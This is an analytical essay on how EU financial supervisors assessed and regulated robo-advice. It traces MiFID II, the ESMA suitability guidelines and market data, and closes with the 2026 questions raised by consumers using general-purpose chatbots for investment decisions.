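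The 2016 report repeated the cautious wording almost exactly. But when the authorities summarised that report in 2018, they wrote that EU laws "can address the risks identified". That is a much stronger claim, and the summary gave no new evidence for it.

Some of the law was also new. MiFID II had applied since January 2018, so national authorities had less than three months' experience of it when they answered the ESAs' survey that March. The Insurance Distribution Directive did not apply until 1 October 2018, almost a month after the report came out. This was a good reason to wait before adding more rules, but it also meant nobody could yet know how well the new ones worked for automated advice.

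The claim is most convincing for risks that affect one client at a time. If a program recommends a risky fund to someone who cannot afford losses, the firm has failed in its duty to give suitable advice, whether the cause was a coding error or a bad assumption. That duty gives much less protection against many tools trading in the same direction (R12), because each recommendation could suit the client who received it. It also does not oblige a firm to keep human advisers for people who need them (R13).

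Coverage also varied by product. Suppose a firm uses one questionnaire to recommend a portfolio of funds, a life insurance policy or an amount to borrow. In France, the securities regulator AMF would supervise the fund recommendation, and the banking and insurance supervisor ACPR would supervise the life insurance recommendation. EU law had no common definition of advice on loans other than mortgages. The ESAs acknowledged this problem in 2016, but their immediate answer was that firms should assess which laws applied to them.

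Several respondents to the 2015 consultation had asked for more harmonisation. The fund managers' association EFAMA wanted a common terminology to replace the separate definitions for pensions, mortgages and investments. Another respondent asked the authorities to develop a template for an EU-wide framework with harmonised suitability requirements. It argued that American robo-advisers had grown faster partly because they had a large market with uniform rules.

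The legal scholars Ringe and Ruof made a similar criticism in *Keeping up with Innovation* (2019), arguing that MiFID II fitted robo-advice poorly. Member states applied and enforced the same rules differently, and it was often hard to tell whether a service was advice, portfolio management or execution-only. That classification determined a firm's duties and sometimes its supervisor. They also cited a 2017 EBA discussion paper, which showed that the law treated robo-advisers offering the same service differently across the EU, and that some were unregulated.

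This last finding weakens the ESAs' argument most, because a law cannot reduce risks at a firm it does not apply to. But Ringe and Ruof also thought that the volume of regulation kept new firms out of the market, so instead of extra duties they proposed a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out a service on real customers under close supervision, with lighter requirements and specific safeguards. Member states would run the sandboxes and the ESAs would provide guidance. Ringe and Ruof conceded that this would take a lot of resources and that regulators might become too close to the firms they were helping.

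Their criticism therefore supports clearer rules more than stricter ones. The ESAs' decision was about additional requirements, and an authority could reject those while still wanting the legislature to clarify the definitions.

Four and a half years after the ESAs' first decision, the European Parliament's economic committee evidently did not regard the matter as settled. It had requested a study from the legal scholar Philipp Maume on whether EU law protected investors effectively or needed reform. The study, *Robo-advisors* (2021), discussed conflicts of interest, the difficulty of supervising algorithms and threats to financial stability.

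### What investment firms got instead

The securities sector did get new guidance. On 28 May 2018 ESMA published *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, which updated its 2012 guidelines and added material on robo-advice. The new guidelines apply to portfolio management as well as advice. Under MiFID II itself, using an electronic system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for its recommendations, and the guidelines explain what this means in practice.

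A revised version, ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), took effect on 3 October 2023. It added detailed guidance on asking clients about sustainability. Many of its recommendations address problems that the Joint Committee had described in 2015:

| Problem | What ESMA recommends |
|---|---|
| The client does not know how the service works | Explain how far humans are involved, how to reach one and whether the questionnaire is the only basis for the advice |
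| The client misreads a question | Use clear language, add examples or pop-up explanations, and consider whether help is available by email or phone |
| Answers contradict each other | Alert the client, or flag the answers for review |
| The client overestimates their own knowledge | Include questions that test what the client understands |
| The client changes answers to get a product | Look for frequent changes to the profile, or changes just before a transaction |
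| Answers go out of date | Decide what to update, how often, and what to do if the client does not reply |

ESMA is particularly wary of letting clients assess themselves. For example, a firm should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. ESMA considers this especially important for robo-advice, because people may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when they deal only with a program.

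Firms need controls to ensure that their risk-profiling software is fit for purpose and produces satisfactory results, because better questions would not reveal a wrong cut-off score in the program. They should also document how their algorithms work, test them regularly and have procedures for dealing with errors, which can include suspending the advice.

The guidelines are not binding in the way a directive is. National authorities and firms must "make every effort to comply", and an authority that does not intend to comply must tell ESMA why. Firms do not have to report whether they comply. ESMA said in 2018 that it did not intend to introduce new requirements, although it expected firms to pay to update questionnaires, algorithms and computer systems.

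For investments, then, the authorities had a good reply to the complaint that they had done nothing. They had done less in the other sectors. EIOPA had an opinion on online sales and a report on good practice for comparison websites. In the opinion, it asked national authorities to make sure that online sellers gave advice where national law required it or where the sellers had advertised their sales as including advice. The EBA was studying automated advice as one of seven examples of financial technology, but that study covered risks and opportunities for banks and payment firms rather than for their customers. Even ESMA's own stakeholder group, though pleased with the 2018 guidelines, raised the question of whether investment firms and insurance distributors were treated equally.

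### How small was the market?

In March 2018 the ESAs surveyed national authorities about what had changed since the 2016 report. The authorities replied that automated advice was growing, "although not very rapidly", and that its scale still seemed quite limited. Most of it was in the securities sector, where firms mainly offered exchange-traded funds and other investment funds. Some authorities also reported automated distribution of insurance, including car, travel and supplementary dental cover. Only a few had seen tools for mortgages or private loans.

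The partnerships between established financial firms and technology companies partly support the ESAs' position. The established firms had clients and knew how to meet regulatory requirements, and a bank that adds an automated tool already has a licence and a supervisor.

No national authority reported new domestic legislation on automated advice. They relied on technology neutrality, the principle that consumers should have the same protection whether a person or a program advises them. But several had published their own guidance or opinions. Germany's BaFin had explained how automated investment advice differs from other automated services, and the Dutch, Luxembourg, Swedish and British authorities had issued documents on robo-advice between 2016 and 2018. A firm operating in all five countries therefore had to consider documents from five national authorities as well as EU law.

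The 2015 discussion paper had quoted a forecast of much faster growth. The research firm MyPrivateBanking expected robo-advisers worldwide to manage $20 billion by the end of 2015 and $450 billion by 2020, which implies growth of about 86% a year. But a worldwide figure is a poor guide to the EU. In January 2019, Ringe and Ruof put the assets of EU robo-advisers at about 6% of those of their American competitors. If the forecast had come true and that ratio had stayed the same, EU robo-advisers would have managed at most about $25 billion.

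The market was small, and rules written mainly for a few young firms could easily have been wrong for later services. But unclear law may have helped to keep the market small, in which case its size was hardly evidence that the law was working well. In the European authorities' own survey, national authorities listed the complexity of the law among the main barriers to growth, especially for smaller firms, along with differing definitions of advice and the lack of common procedures for proving identity online. They also mentioned consumers' lack of trust.

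### Had the risks really not materialised?

The 2018 documents are not quite consistent on whether the risks had materialised. In the report's summary, the Joint Committee of the ESAs referred to a "lack of materialisation of the identified risks". ESMA's press release, *ESAs report finds automation in financial advice slowly growing* (2018), also stated that the risks had not materialised. In the report's conclusion, however, the Committee mentioned only "no significant change" in the risks, which is a weaker claim because a risk can stay the same while some people are already losing money from it.

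The evidence for the stronger claim was thin. Complaint figures were low, but very few national authorities had client numbers, so most could not calculate a complaint rate or tell whether the low figures simply reflected a small number of clients.

Complaints are also a poor measure of unsuitable advice, because clients may not notice the problem until markets fall.

Several supervisors had looked for problems themselves through inspections or reviews. Others reported no specific work on automated advice because, under technology neutrality, they supervised these firms alongside all other firms. That may be a sensible way to organise supervision, but a general inspection is less likely to reveal a fault in an algorithm than one focused on automated advice.

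Where supervisors did look, they found problems, such as the faulty risk-profiling algorithm and the mis-selling in France. In May 2018, Britain's FCA published a review of firms offering automated portfolio management and advice. Ringe and Ruof cite it as showing that robo-advisers had significant problems complying with their MiFID obligations. The Joint Committee mentioned in its report that the FCA had published findings but did not describe them.

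None of this shows widespread harm, and the 2016 report claimed only that widespread harm was less likely while the market was small. That claim still held in 2018. The statement that the risks had not materialised went further than the evidence allowed. It also fitted badly with the authorities' stated purpose in 2015 of identifying risks before they harmed consumers. They could reasonably reply that identifying a risk early does not always mean regulating it early, but then they needed to be able to tell when to regulate.

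The 2018 report set no date for another survey and no threshold, such as a number of clients or an amount of assets, that would trigger one. It also included no request for national authorities to start collecting the client figures they lacked.

### The argument in 2026

The biggest change since 2018 is that consumers can now ask a general-purpose chatbot what to do with their money. The best figures come from Britain, which is no longer in the EU. The FCA surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. Two thirds regularly use AI for help with investing, and about 38% would be happy to base an investment decision solely on what an AI tool told them, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*.

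Many of them misunderstand their legal position. In the same survey, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation if they acted on it and lost money. The FCA says that it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but that its rules would probably cover tools set up specifically to give financial advice. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that an FCA board member warned in October 2026 that this boundary was blurring. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the regulator also urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer.

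A chatbot can easily meet the Joint Committee's three criteria from 2015. The consumer uses it directly, types in personal information and may get an answer that reasonably looks like advice. If someone enters their age, savings and plans and the chatbot names a particular fund as a good match, the answer also resembles a personal recommendation under MiFID II. It is less clear whether the company behind a general-purpose chatbot provides an investment service as a professional business, as a firm must do to fall under the directive. The ESAs' first argument depends on this, because technology neutrality helps only when there is a regulated firm to hold responsible.

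For regulated firms, ESMA has kept to the same approach. In a May 2024 public statement on AI in retail investment services, it reminded firms that their MiFID II duties still apply when they use AI. The statement also covered staff who use outside chatbots without their managers' knowledge. In March 2025, ESMA published a warning for consumers about using AI to invest.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across sectors but covers financial advice only in part. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice. A program that scores loan applicants would therefore face stricter requirements than one that recommends funds for a pension. The Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple decision tree may fall outside it. It requires chatbot providers to ensure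 users know they are dealing with a machine, but users can't judge the quality of the advice from that disclosure.

The Retail Investment Strategy, which the European Commission proposed in May 2023 to amend the rules on investments and insurance together, is closer to what the critics of 2016 wanted. One provision would have let independent advisers skip the questions about a client's knowledge and experience if they recommended only diversified, simple and low-cost products. Many robo-advisers' portfolios of exchange-traded funds could fit that description, so the change might have made their questionnaires shorter. Mitra (2026) reported in *Member states split over EU retail strategy* that governments were still divided over the package in June 2026. The package would also leave the gap in banking, because it does not cover advice on loans or deposits.
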